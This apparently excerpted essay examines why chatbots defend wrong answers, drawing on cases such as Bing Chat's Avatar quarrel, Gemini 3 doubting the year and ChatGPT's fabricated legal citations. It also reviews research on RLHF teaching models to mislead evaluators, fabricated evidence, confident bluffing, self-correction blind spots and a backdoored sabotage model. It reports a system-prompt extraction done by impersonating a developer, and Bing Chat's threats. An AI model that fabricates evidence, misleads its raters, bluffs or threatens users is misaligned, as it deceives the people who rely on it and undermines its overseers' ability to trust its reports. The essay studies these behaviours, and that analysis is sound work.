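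Castel also relied on the lawyers' false statements about their own conduct. Schwartz had said that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but he conceded at the hearing that it had been his only research apart from a failed attempt with another service. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the filings, had asked for more time, saying he was away on vacation. Schwartz was actually the one away, and Castel found that LoDuca knew the statement was false and that it helped to hide Schwartz's role. Schwartz further damaged his credibility by giving two incompatible accounts of when and why he had questioned ChatGPT.

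Castel accepted that the lawyers had not submitted the fake cases for financial gain or out of personal hostility. He could find bad faith without identifying a deeper motive, as long as he had evidence that they knew, or had avoided knowing, that what they told the court was false.

A chatbot transcript can show some of the same things. It shows whether the user warned the chatbot, and it can contain false statements about the chatbot's own conduct, such as ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked. It can also contain shifting explanations, as when Gemini 3 found a new sign of forgery in each document. A person's shifting story suggests concealment because he remembers what happened and should be able to keep his account consistent. A chatbot has no such memory, so its explanations can shift even when there is nothing to conceal.

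Conscious avoidance is harder to detect, because a refusal to check counts as avoidance only if the system already represented its answer as probably false. Bing Chat's refusal to hear the user's reasons looks like avoidance from the outside, and ChatGPT Voice never consulted the stronger model available to it, but this behavior alone doesn't show how either system represented its answer. Castel could establish that Schwartz had such doubts from his testimony about the failed search. A user with a screenshot has only the disputed statements, and questioning the chatbot produces more text of the same kind, which is not a substitute for sworn testimony.

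### Training that rewards convincing answers

Training could give a chatbot something like a motive, even if the chatbot plans nothing. A common form of post-training is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, both earn the same reward. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one full of qualifications, and that models therefore learn to assert things. The paper argues from incentives and does not measure the effect.

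Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did measure it. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers gave 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and gave 10 students who knew the programming language ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups received extra pay for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

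Training made people approve the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the outputs were hardly more correct than before. The clearest change was in how often people accepted wrong outputs. On the reading task, the share of wrong outputs they accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent when the reward came from a model trained on judgements of this task, and from 47 to 70 percent when it came from a model trained on general chat preferences. In programming it rose from 30 to 48 percent. At least 71 percent of the evaluators in each setting made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible participants do not explain the result. Evaluators also spent at least as long on those outputs on average, which suggests that they were not making less effort.

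Some of the models' behaviour resembles the defences in the recorded cases. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and the later ones were more convincing. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Before training, the model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

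Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models. This suggests that a model can learn to mislead people without the internal activity found in a model trained for sabotage, although a detector's failure is weak evidence that there was nothing to detect.

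*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later reported that the experiment's software had cut off most of each passage before passing it to the model. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model received fewer than 500. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who inspected the code, had another model, GPT-4o, compare the full and shortened versions. It judged that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could no longer be answered. The model that assigned rewards received none of the passage. In the researchers' rerun, the trained model answered about 98 percent of questions with the same letter.

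They then repeated the version with general chat preferences, using the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people. The software cut off about a third of the programming problems, but *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, says its authors would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect on programming.

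In a reply on the same page, the original researchers stand by their claim. They say that cutting off long texts is common outside the largest laboratories, and that they hid the passage from the reward model because real raters do not have time to check long documents. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, but a weaker defence of training a model that could rarely work out the answer. Together, the two studies suggest a narrower conclusion than the original title. A model probably learns to argue for wrong answers when it can't find the right one and whoever rewards it can't check, but giving the right answer may bring more reward when the model can find it.

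Two newer studies give the general idea some support. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 percent of answers received the top rating, and all four kinds became more common. On questions about politics, for example, vague wording rose by about 10 percent and unverified claims by about 4. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) made the incentive explicit by rewarding two small models solely for changing a listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the models' fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also became pushier, using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

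The fabrication carried over from the training task to house showings and nutrition, which the models had not practised. Behaviour that persists across settings like this comes close to a motive, though it doesn't require a plan. But the researchers rewarded only persuasion. Their result shows what such a reward can do to a model, but it doesn't show how much the training of an ordinary chatbot rewards persuasion.

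This kind of training explains some of the recorded cases much better than others. A system that had learned to satisfy people who do not check could be expected to give calm assurances, as ChatGPT did when it said Varghese was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The training is a poor explanation for Bing Chat's insults, since few raters would reward a chatbot for calling them stubborn. Bing Chat may not even have had this training. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and fine-tuned the model on sample dialogues, and later added that this had been confirmed. The commenter also quoted a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the system needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". If that is right, the most famous hostile defence of an error came from a chatbot that had received too little of this training.

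### Whether the words reveal an aim

A common objection in the discussion of Hubinger's post is that his examples invite readers to find human psychology in text. One commenter argued that the literal meaning of a model's output need not correspond to anything in the computation behind it. A model can write that it is thinking about ways to kill someone without any part of it modelling that person or how to kill them. An output that leads to harm, or at least seems designed to, would be better evidence. The same applies to milder statements. Bing Chat's claim that the user had given it only reasons to doubt him was a natural line in a quarrel and need not describe how the system arrived at the year 2022.

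Another commenter replied in terms of likelihood ratios. People who are not planning a murder very rarely announce one, so an announcement is evidence of a plan even if murder was very unlikely to begin with. Someone answered that an actor playing a villain says such things without meaning them. This answer is somewhat persuasive for a language model, which has learned from many stories and online arguments and can produce hostile lines without any hostile aim. That makes the ratio smaller than it would be for a person, but not necessarily equal to one. A more cautious commenter would have bet fairly strongly against the threats reflecting any intent, but knew of no principled way to distinguish hallucination from planning and thought it overconfident to say that the threats implied nothing. This cautious position seems about right for defended errors too.

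One reader proposed a way to test whether Bing Chat would act on its threats. The user would tell it that seeing a certain actor's name would endanger the user's life, then provoke it by bringing up attempts to override its instructions. A chatbot that meant its threats might then use the name. Another reader tried this in about five conversations. In most of them, Bing Chat's replies became annoyed, sometimes angry, and it ended the conversation, but it never used the name. This is weak evidence, because the attempts were few and informal, and a chatbot that ends the conversation has little opportunity to do harm. The test was still a good one because it looked for behavior that a hostile aim should produce but an angry tone alone should not.

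Defenders of the alarmed reading also reply that a stable and harmful tendency matters whatever its cause. One commenter imagined a future model with access to the web that writes a threat and then has to continue from it. Its next action would follow from that threat, and the victim would not care whether the model was only playing a part. Likewise, the motive would matter little to a user whom a chatbot misled about a court case. This reply gives Microsoft a good reason to fix its chatbot, but those who rely on it are no longer defending the claim about motive.

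This view also needs evidence that the tendency is stable, and the user reports under Hubinger's post are mixed. One user had had only about four conversations with Bing Chat when it became defensive over a harmless question about pictures made of text characters. Another had used it for about a week, mostly for searches and friendly conversation, and clearly remembered only one defensive exchange. A third thought that particular triggers caused the hostility, as calling a person "kiddo" might, and that the same prompts would not have had a similar effect on ChatGPT. These users chose to write about their impressions of a strange new product, and none of them counted how often it behaved normally.

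## The view that the chatbot is too confident in its answer

Another explanation is that the chatbot gives its own answer too much weight, without any bad motive. It is like someone who is sure he locked the door and trusts his memory more than he should.

A chatbot can be overconfident in at least two ways. Its knowledge may be out of date, leaving it nearly certain of something that used to be true. It may also become more confident in an answer just because it has already given it. Outdated knowledge explains Gemini 3's behaviour fairly well, but it can't explain why ChatGPT Voice kept counting three e's in "seventeen", since the word's spelling hasn't changed.

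### How outdated knowledge leads to an accusation

A sailor just back from a year at sea may well take a banknote of a new design for a forgery, and then suspect the shopkeeper who gave it to him, although he has nothing against her. Gemini 3 may have come to accuse Karpathy of faking documents in much the same way, and Bayes' rule shows how.

Suppose a system is 99.9 percent sure that the year is 2024 and leaves 0.1 percent for 2025, so the odds in favour of 2025 are 1 to 999. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The user then shows it a news article from 2025. If it is 2025, a user in this argument would almost certainly produce such an article. If it is 2024, the article must be fake, and perhaps one user in 50 would fake an article to test or tease a chatbot. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 50, which raises the odds in favour of 2025 to 50 to 999, a probability of about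 5 percent. The system has updated correctly and is still about 95 percent sure that the article is fake.

More articles help little, because someone who has faked one may well fake another. If half of the fakers would do so, a second article has a likelihood ratio of only 2 and raises the probability of 2025 to about 9 percent. A live web search is much stronger evidence because the user can't easily tamper with the results. If the system's estimated chance of a search made in 2024 returning pages from 2025 is 1 in 10,000, such a result moves the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of 2025. This matches what Karpathy saw, when the model rejected one document after another and then accepted the date as soon as it could search.

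On this view, the chatbot need not be hostile to accuse the user. Once it has ruled out that the year is 2025, the only explanation left for the article is that it is fake, and the user is the obvious person to have made it.

The mistake lies in the starting odds. If the system had begun by treating 2024 and 2025 as equally likely, one article would have raised its probability for 2025 to 98 percent. Even equal odds would have been too low for 2025, because companies usually release a model months after its training data ends, and people then use it for months or years. If Gemini 3's training data ended in 2024, according to its reply to Karpathy, almost nobody could have been talking to it that year. A well-calibrated system would have taken this into account, so the accusation still came from a failure of competence, though the failure had little to do with how the system handled the evidence.

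This explanation can become too flexible, because a high enough starting confidence can explain any amount of stubbornness. Some users reported that Gemini 3 doubted the date even when it had search results. Perhaps the model took the whole conversation for a test or a piece of fiction, in which fake search results would be as likely as real ones, but an explanation that could fit any observation has little value. The concession to Karpathy is better evidence, because the explanation predicts it.

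A wrong belief about the date also doesn't have to lead to an argument. Gemini 3's doubts about the date never appeared in the replies Alice Blair received. Karpathy got into an argument with the model because he was trying to change its belief about the date.

Outdated knowledge explains Bing Chat's behavior less well. The chatbot's internal knowledge reportedly ended in 2021, which would explain why it said the Avatar sequel had not come out. But it then correctly said that it was February 2023, which a system nearly certain that it was 2022 would not have done. Something else must explain why it withdrew the correct date and kept its claim about the film.

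### The pull of an answer already given

Bing Chat may have stuck to its claim about the film because it had already made that claim. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small, openly available model from Google, and asked it 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. For example, the model had to choose whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak was 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers chose how far the wrong answers were from the right ones so that the model would get about three quarters of the questions right.

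The experiment had two turns. In the first, the model answered the question, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They had used a separate set of questions to rescale these probabilities to roughly match how often the model was right. In the second turn, they told the model what another language model had answered and asked for a final answer. They had invented this adviser, and they made its answer agree with the model's, disagree with it, or appear as "xx", which conveyed nothing. They also told the model how often the adviser was right, from 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, up to 100 percent.

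The researchers also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. In half of the conditions the transcript still contained the answer, and in the other half it read "My answer is xx" instead. The transcript was the model's only record of its answer, so this removed the answer completely. Researchers can't do that with human volunteers, who remember what they chose.

Gemma 3 12B gave a different final answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1 percent of the time when that answer was visible. When it could see its answer and received no usable advice, it never changed its answer. Seeing that it had already given an answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, an effect called *choice-supportive bias*.

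A model that can't see its first answer will sometimes pick the other one by chance, so the 32.5 percent doesn't measure how often models carefully reconsider. The comparison is still informative because the two conditions used the same question and advice and differed only in whether the model could see its first answer.

Kumaran and colleagues ran further experiments to find the source of the bias. They tested whether the model was simply copying its earlier answer without looking at the question again. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it could get right every time, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed these planted answers 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for answers it had really given, so it was not just copying. But it still kept about a quarter of the planted answers, despite being able to tell even numbers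 from odd ones. The figure averages over the different kinds of advice, so the invented adviser may have caused some of these failures.

The bias might also have arisen because words in the conversation outweigh knowledge stored during training. To test this, the researchers made up 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the conversation contained both the model's earlier answer and the relevant facts. The bias was about as large as before. The model changed its answer 33.2 percent of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 17.2 percent when it was visible.

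In the most revealing experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. The model changed the answer 31.3 percent of the time when it was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only seeing its own answer made the model more reluctant to change. One would expect roughly the opposite from a good reasoner, because another model's answer is a second opinion with at least some new information, while the model's own answer contains nothing it could not work out again from the question. However, the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have encouraged Gemma to ignore that model's answer.

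This bias offers a fairly natural reading of the Avatar conversation. On this reading, the claim about the film had an advantage unrelated to evidence because Bing Chat had already made it. But the bias doesn't explain why Bing Chat kept that claim rather than the date, which was also its own answer and a more recent one.

### Why the same models also give in too easily

The experiment makes it harder to explain chatbots' stubbornness by overconfidence, because the models also gave too much weight to opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues showed this by comparing the models with an *ideal observer*, an imaginary reasoner that follows Bayes' rule exactly.

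Suppose the ideal observer is 80 percent confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks the other option. If the observer's answer is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30 percent of the time. If the observer's answer is wrong, the adviser is right, which happens 70 percent of the time. The new confidence is:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

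The observer's confidence should therefore fall from 80 percent to about 63 percent, but it should still keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the observer was at the start, so keeping its answer when a decent adviser disagrees is often correct.

When its first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence, on average, about 2.6 times as much as the ideal observer. In this example, an overreaction of that size would lower its confidence from 80 percent to about 37 percent, and it would switch to the wrong side of the bet. When the adviser agreed, the model changed its confidence only about 1.1 times as much as the ideal observer.

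The researchers also measured how confident the model had to be before it would usually reject advice. When the adviser was right 70 percent of the time, the model usually switched answers until its own confidence reached 96 percent. The ideal observer would have stopped switching at 70 percent. The model usually switched at confidence levels below 77 percent even when the adviser was right only half the time, which made the advice worthless. Above these thresholds, the model abruptly became hard to persuade.

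Kumaran and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be part of the reason, because training on human approval can make models too deferential. They don't think it is the whole explanation. If it were, models should also overreact to agreement, and seeing their own answer should not make them so much firmer.

So two tendencies work against each other. Seeing its own answer makes a model hold on to it, and hearing an objection makes it let go. The balance differs between models, as the share of answers they changed after opposing advice shows:

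| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that ChatGPT used for a long time, hardly benefited from seeing its own answer when the adviser disagreed, and it gave way more than four times out of five. If these results carried over to ordinary conversations, a chatbot running on GPT-4o would probably be much better known for caving than for arguing.

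The recorded cases could come from systems that normally give way, because people share a screenshot of a chatbot that insists it is 2022, but few would bother to share one of a chatbot that gives up a correct answer. This would reconcile the experiment with the cases, but it doesn't explain why the chatbots held firm in those particular conversations. The thresholds suggest, as a partial answer, that a system is most likely to defend an error when it started out extremely sure of it. Gemini 3 may have been that sure about the year.

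The experiment also leaves out most of what makes the recorded cases striking. The model could reply only by naming an option, so it couldn't invent evidence, blame a phone or demand an apology. It was challenged once, by an adviser with a stated accuracy, rather than by a user who had proof and kept returning to the point. Two turns also can't show whether a model holds on to an answer more strongly as it repeats it over a long conversation. And because most of the first answers were correct, most of the answers the model kept were correct too, so the results show how strongly a model holds on to its answers in general rather than how often it defends errors.

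### Whether it matters whose error it is

A second line of research studies errors directly. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) took questions with a known answer and inserted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. If a model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

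Tsui's simplest example is the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected this at some length when it came from the user, but when the same claim appeared in its own reply, the model stopped without correcting the error.

Tsui summarises the difference in a number that he calls the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate on its own errors / success rate on the user's errors)

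A blind spot of zero means that a model recovers from its own errors as often as from others' errors, and a blind spot of 100 percent means that it never recovers from its own. The average was 64.5 percent across 14 openly available models and three sets of problems, which ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Two of Anthropic's commercial models also showed the effect, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 52.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4 percent.

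Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers commonly fine-tune chatbots on polished answers that don't show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "however", and found that the typical answer in five widely used collections contained none. He also examined three collections written by *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. In two of them, the typical answer contained between 30 and 170 of these words. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

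He then tested whether different training would change the blind spot. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from a reasoning collection reduced its blind spot by 76 percent on average. On school mathematics problems, it fell from 97 percent to 35 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no new training, reduced the blind spot of the 14 models by 89 percent on average. If one word is enough to make a model fix its mistake, the model was probably not deliberately protecting it.

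Tsui also measured how the internal activity of two small models differed between errors in the user's message and errors in their own reply. Pushing the activity towards the state for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors, while a random push of the same size generally had little effect, at least at moderate strengths. This is good evidence that whose error it is affects whether the model corrects it.

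The 64.5 percent figure probably exaggerates how much this matters in practice, since Tsui inserted the errors himself. When he took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to spot the rest. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound and warns that 64.5 percent doesn't measure how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

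More importantly, nobody in this experiment objects to the model's answer. A user who writes "that's wrong" gives the model a new turn and a reason to look again, which might have an effect similar to "Wait". The blind spot therefore better explains why a chatbot fails to notice its mistake than why it defends it. ChatGPT Voice did something similar when it spelled out "seventeen" correctly and, in the same reply, counted three e's. Its refusal to change the number after Husk had pointed out the fourth e several times is harder to explain this way.

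Kumaran and colleagues' test with even numbers supports the same conclusion. Their model did get a new turn, and it rejected about three quarters of the planted errors. A new turn seems to help a good deal, although the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

### What a chatbot's stated confidence measures

So far, "too confident" has mostly meant that a model assigns too much probability to its answer, but users see only the confidence that the chatbot expresses in words.

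This kind of confidence is often too high. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Haiku were overconfident every time they judged their accuracy in advance, but Claude Sonnet was underconfident in both studies that included it. People were overconfident in two of the three studies in which they made such judgments. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models, like people, are underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, although difficulty affects their confidence less than it affects people's.

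Sometimes the problem is less a chatbot's high average confidence than how little its confidence differs between right and wrong answers. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* tested four systems on 237 questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. Gemini 2.0 Pro gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 204 of its 205 right answers, but also to 30 of its 32 wrong ones. It was therefore right 87 percent of the time when it was highly confident, but the score hardly helped to identify the wrong answers. The other three systems similarly gave high scores to between 88 and 94 percent of their wrong answers. If a chatbot sounds equally sure of nearly everything, users can learn very little from how sure it sounds when it defends a particular claim.

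A more recent experiment suggests that a model's stated confidence may not be mainly an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and could either commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or abstain and say "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they stated their confidence.

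He then asked how well the stated confidence predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model would commit to it. His measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal would score 0.5 and a perfect one would score 1. In four models that did not reason at length, stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68 on correctness, depending on the model, the questions and the wording of the scale. The probabilities that the same models assigned to their answers did better, scoring between 0.62 and 0.80.

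Stated confidence predicted commitment considerably better than it predicted correctness. The gap between the two scores was typically 0.13 when models chose from a scale of labels and 0.20 when they gave a number from 0 to 100. For the underlying probabilities, the gap was typically only about 0.02.

A less interesting explanation is that stated confidence is just a poor estimate of correctness, and the model commits whenever that estimate is high enough. Stated confidence would then still predict commitment very well. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the underlying probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit, but was close to useless for predicting whether it was right. This step assumes that the probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer, which seems reasonable but is hard to verify.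 In Gemma 4, he could also shift the model's later decisions by changing the internal activity linked to stated confidence. Four reasoning models showed the same general pattern in their answers.

If this is right, a chatbot's "I am very confident" means something closer to "I am going to stand by this". Bing Chat's claim to be "very confident" that the year was 2022 would then have been a decent sign that it would keep defending that answer, but weak evidence that the answer was correct.

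The result also complicates the overconfidence view, because a tendency to stand by answers partly regardless of their truth is not exactly a mistaken estimate. Someone who suspects a bad motive might point to that tendency. But the models' choices were still related to whether they were right. The four models Kumaran tested that did not reason at length abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points in every combination of model and question set he tried. The models were also only choosing whether to show or withhold an answer, not arguing with anyone, so the result is weak evidence of what a model would do to win a dispute.

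### How grading rewards a confident guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for false but confident answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns pre-training. They imagine a test in which a model has to tell valid statements from errors, with half of the statements being errors. They prove that, under certain conditions, the rate at which a model produces errors is at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes on this test. A model that misjudged 10 percent of the statements would therefore produce errors about 20 percent of the time or more. Birthdays are particularly difficult because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20 percent of the birthdays in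 the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20 percent wrong after pre-training, even if the text contains no errors.

This explains why a model lacks an answer, but not why it guesses instead of admitting that. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it, however unlikely it is to be right. Students face the same incentive in an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers, and some bluff.

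Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both can reliably answer 70 of them. On the other 30, a guess has a one in five chance of being right. A model that answers "I don't know" to those 30 scores 70, while a model that always guesses scores about 76 and gives about 24 false answers. Developers who select for high scores will prefer the guesser. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would score about 52 and the other model would still score 70. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests along these lines, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

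Wen and colleagues ran an experiment on a different incentive, in which a model could gain by misleading people who couldn't check its answers. Here the grader knows every correct answer, so the model fools nobody, but the grading still rewards confident guessing. Training could therefore produce a chatbot that bluffs even if it never rewarded the chatbot for deceiving anyone.

The argument applies most directly to the first answer. These tests usually ask a question once and grade the reply, so they don't reward or penalize how a model responds to an objection. A habit of bluffing might plausibly carry over to the next turn, since a student who has guessed in an oral exam also gains little by admitting it when the examiner asks if she is sure. Kalai and colleagues don't test whether this happens.

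The three birthdays also show that a confident answer need not reflect a firm belief. A model that had learned the wrong date would presumably have repeated it, as Gemini 3 kept to 2024. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different precise date on each attempt, so the certainty was only in the wording. Similarly, in Husk's videos, ChatGPT's voice mode counted two e's in "seventeen" once and three another time. When ChatGPT refused to give up the three, it was defending a number that it might not have produced if he had started the conversation again.

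## The view that the chatbot is playing a character who argues

Overconfidence can explain why a chatbot keeps a wrong answer, but not why Bing Chat, when it was wrong about the date, called its user stubborn and asked him to apologise. People say such things when they quarrel, and a language model is trained on text that includes a great many quarrels. On this view, the model was writing the lines of a character who argues.

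### How a transcript turns into a quarrel

In pre-training, a model learns to continue text by all sorts of people. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares the resulting model to the laws of physics, which apply to people with conflicting aims but have no aims themselves. In the same way, a model can write a character who wants something and then one who wants the opposite.

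*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, later published in Nature) describes how a chatbot ends up with a particular character. The operator's instructions introduce a character, usually friendly and helpful, and the model writes lines to suit it. But the instructions can only sketch the character, and the conversation then adds to the sketch or overwrites it. A user can therefore accidentally lead the model into a part its designers never intended.

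Shanahan and colleagues think the model resembles an improvising actor more than one with a script. Their example is the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, while a plain chatbot just produces answers that fit its earlier ones, without picking one. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They argue that many characters likewise fit the conversation at any point, and that each new line rules some of them out.

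The probability of the next line is then an average over all the characters who might be speaking:

P(line | transcript) = Σ P(character | transcript) × P(line | character, transcript)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two characters fit the start of a conversation. One is obliging, has a probability of 95 percent, and argues one time in ten when the user objects. The other is quarrelsome, has a probability of 5 percent, and argues nine times in ten. The chance that the chatbot argues when the user first objects is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 14 percent.

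If the chatbot does argue, its reply joins the transcript and, being much more typical of the quarrelsome character, makes that character more likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that character rises from 5 to about 32 percent, and the chance that the next reply also argues rises to 36 percent. After a second argumentative reply, the chance that the next one argues is 75 percent. These increases come only from the chatbot's own replies, not from new information about the disputed fact. If the chatbot had conceded at the start, the probability of the quarrelsome character would have fallen below 1 percent.

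A reply produced partly by chance can therefore set the tone for the rest of the conversation. Similarly, *Simulators* says that a model that attempts an answer too early in its reasoning may spend the rest of the text rationalising it.

This account also fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model stopped favouring its earlier answer once the researchers attributed that answer to another model. Characters usually stand by what they have said, but have less reason to defend someone else's statements. Overconfidence in one's own answers would produce the same result, so the experiment can't show which view is right.

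### What Microsoft told Bing Chat to be

Bing Chat's system prompt shows the character Microsoft intended. Willison reprints the version that a student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI. Other people extracted nearly the same text by different methods, and Microsoft's director of communications confirmed to The Verge that the prompt was genuine.

In its instructions, Microsoft called the chatbot by its codename, Sydney, and asked for reasoning that was "rigorous, intelligent and defensible" and replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". It also told the chatbot to avoid being vague and to identify as "Bing Search", not as an assistant.

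The word "defensible" in the prompt is a weak explanation for the quarrel, because reasoning can be defensible without the speaker defending every conclusion. The prompt also gave Sydney reason to be modest, since it included a warning that the chatbot's internal knowledge could be inaccurate and an instruction to search the web whenever a user wanted information.

Other parts of the prompt show more clearly in the Avatar exchange. The chatbot's claim to have been around since 2009 fits its instruction to identify as the search engine. Microsoft had also asked for informative, entertaining and engaging replies. The chatbot called itself "helpful, informative, and engaging", and later said it had tried to inform and entertain the user, not bore him.

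Microsoft had told the chatbot to always suggest short replies for the user to send next, which explains the button with the ready-made apology. In a quarrel, the model was effectively writing lines for both sides. The shared vocabulary is what one would expect from a model writing a character from a description, though it could partly be coincidence, since these are common words.

The threat to von Hagen, one of Hubinger's examples, also looks different in context. Von Hagen had introduced the dilemma himself by asking whether it was more important for the chatbot to protect its rules from him or to avoid harming him. The chatbot put its rules first and then repeated several of them almost word for word, including one against creative writing for influential politicians. It had also searched the web for his name and found his posts about its prompt. By then the conversation contained most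 of the elements of a story about an AI confronting a hacker.

ChatGPT had learned how to behave from human feedback. Willison guessed from the detailed prompt that Microsoft might have skipped that training and simply described the character it wanted to a powerful new model. He suggested, half joking, that the request for entertaining and engaging replies might explain the chatbot's weirdness.

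This remains a conjecture, because a company can write a detailed prompt for a model it has also trained extensively. A commenter on Hubinger's post claimed that it had been confirmed, but OpenAI's reported warning to Microsoft supports only a weaker version, that Bing Chat had some of this training but not enough.

After Microsoft limited the length of conversations, Willison said that the threats and declarations of love seemed to come in longer ones, and guessed that the rules might have dropped out of the text the model could take in at once. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier suggestion that the rules produced the strange character, because losing them should then have weakened it. The Avatar exchange was probably too short for this to happen, and echoes of the prompt near its end suggest that the model could still read the rules.

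Willison also reprints a reply in which Bing Chat defended its reputation without a long argument. A Twitter user gave it a link to Willison's article and mentioned the article's claim that the chatbot had thought the year was 2022. The chatbot looked up the page and called it "a fictional story". It said the conversation was fake and included things it "would never say", and it accused Willison of using a fake date.

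The user had barely challenged the chatbot, but the page it had just looked up contained the whole Avatar quarrel, so the model may have been continuing that quarrel. Overconfidence explains the reply about as well, because a system that is sure it is polite and has the date right would naturally doubt an article that reports otherwise.

### Whether an argumentative character can back down

Some people think a chatbot that has turned hostile can't easily turn back. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a forum post from March 2023, is named after the mischievous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. It argues that a single rude reply can rule out a polite character, who would almost never be rude. Polite replies can't rule out a rude character, though, because rude characters are sometimes polite. As evidence, the post cites screenshots of Bing Chat, including the Avatar exchange, in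 which the chatbot becomes rude and never becomes friendly again.

The post also claims that describing a good character makes its opposite easier to bring out, partly because stories that mention a rule often break it. Too much praise can also backfire, because a prompt that gives a character an IQ of 9,000 reads like bad fiction, where supposedly brilliant people make stupid mistakes whenever the plot requires it. Microsoft's request for "rigorous, intelligent" reasoning was much milder, so excessive praise probably explains little about Bing Chat.

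Commenters on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* disputed its mathematics. In one commenter's example, a polite character always writes A, a rude character writes A or B with equal probability, and the two characters are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds that the polite character is speaking. Even in an endless conversation, the chance of seeing a B is 50 percent, which is the chance that the character was rude from the start.

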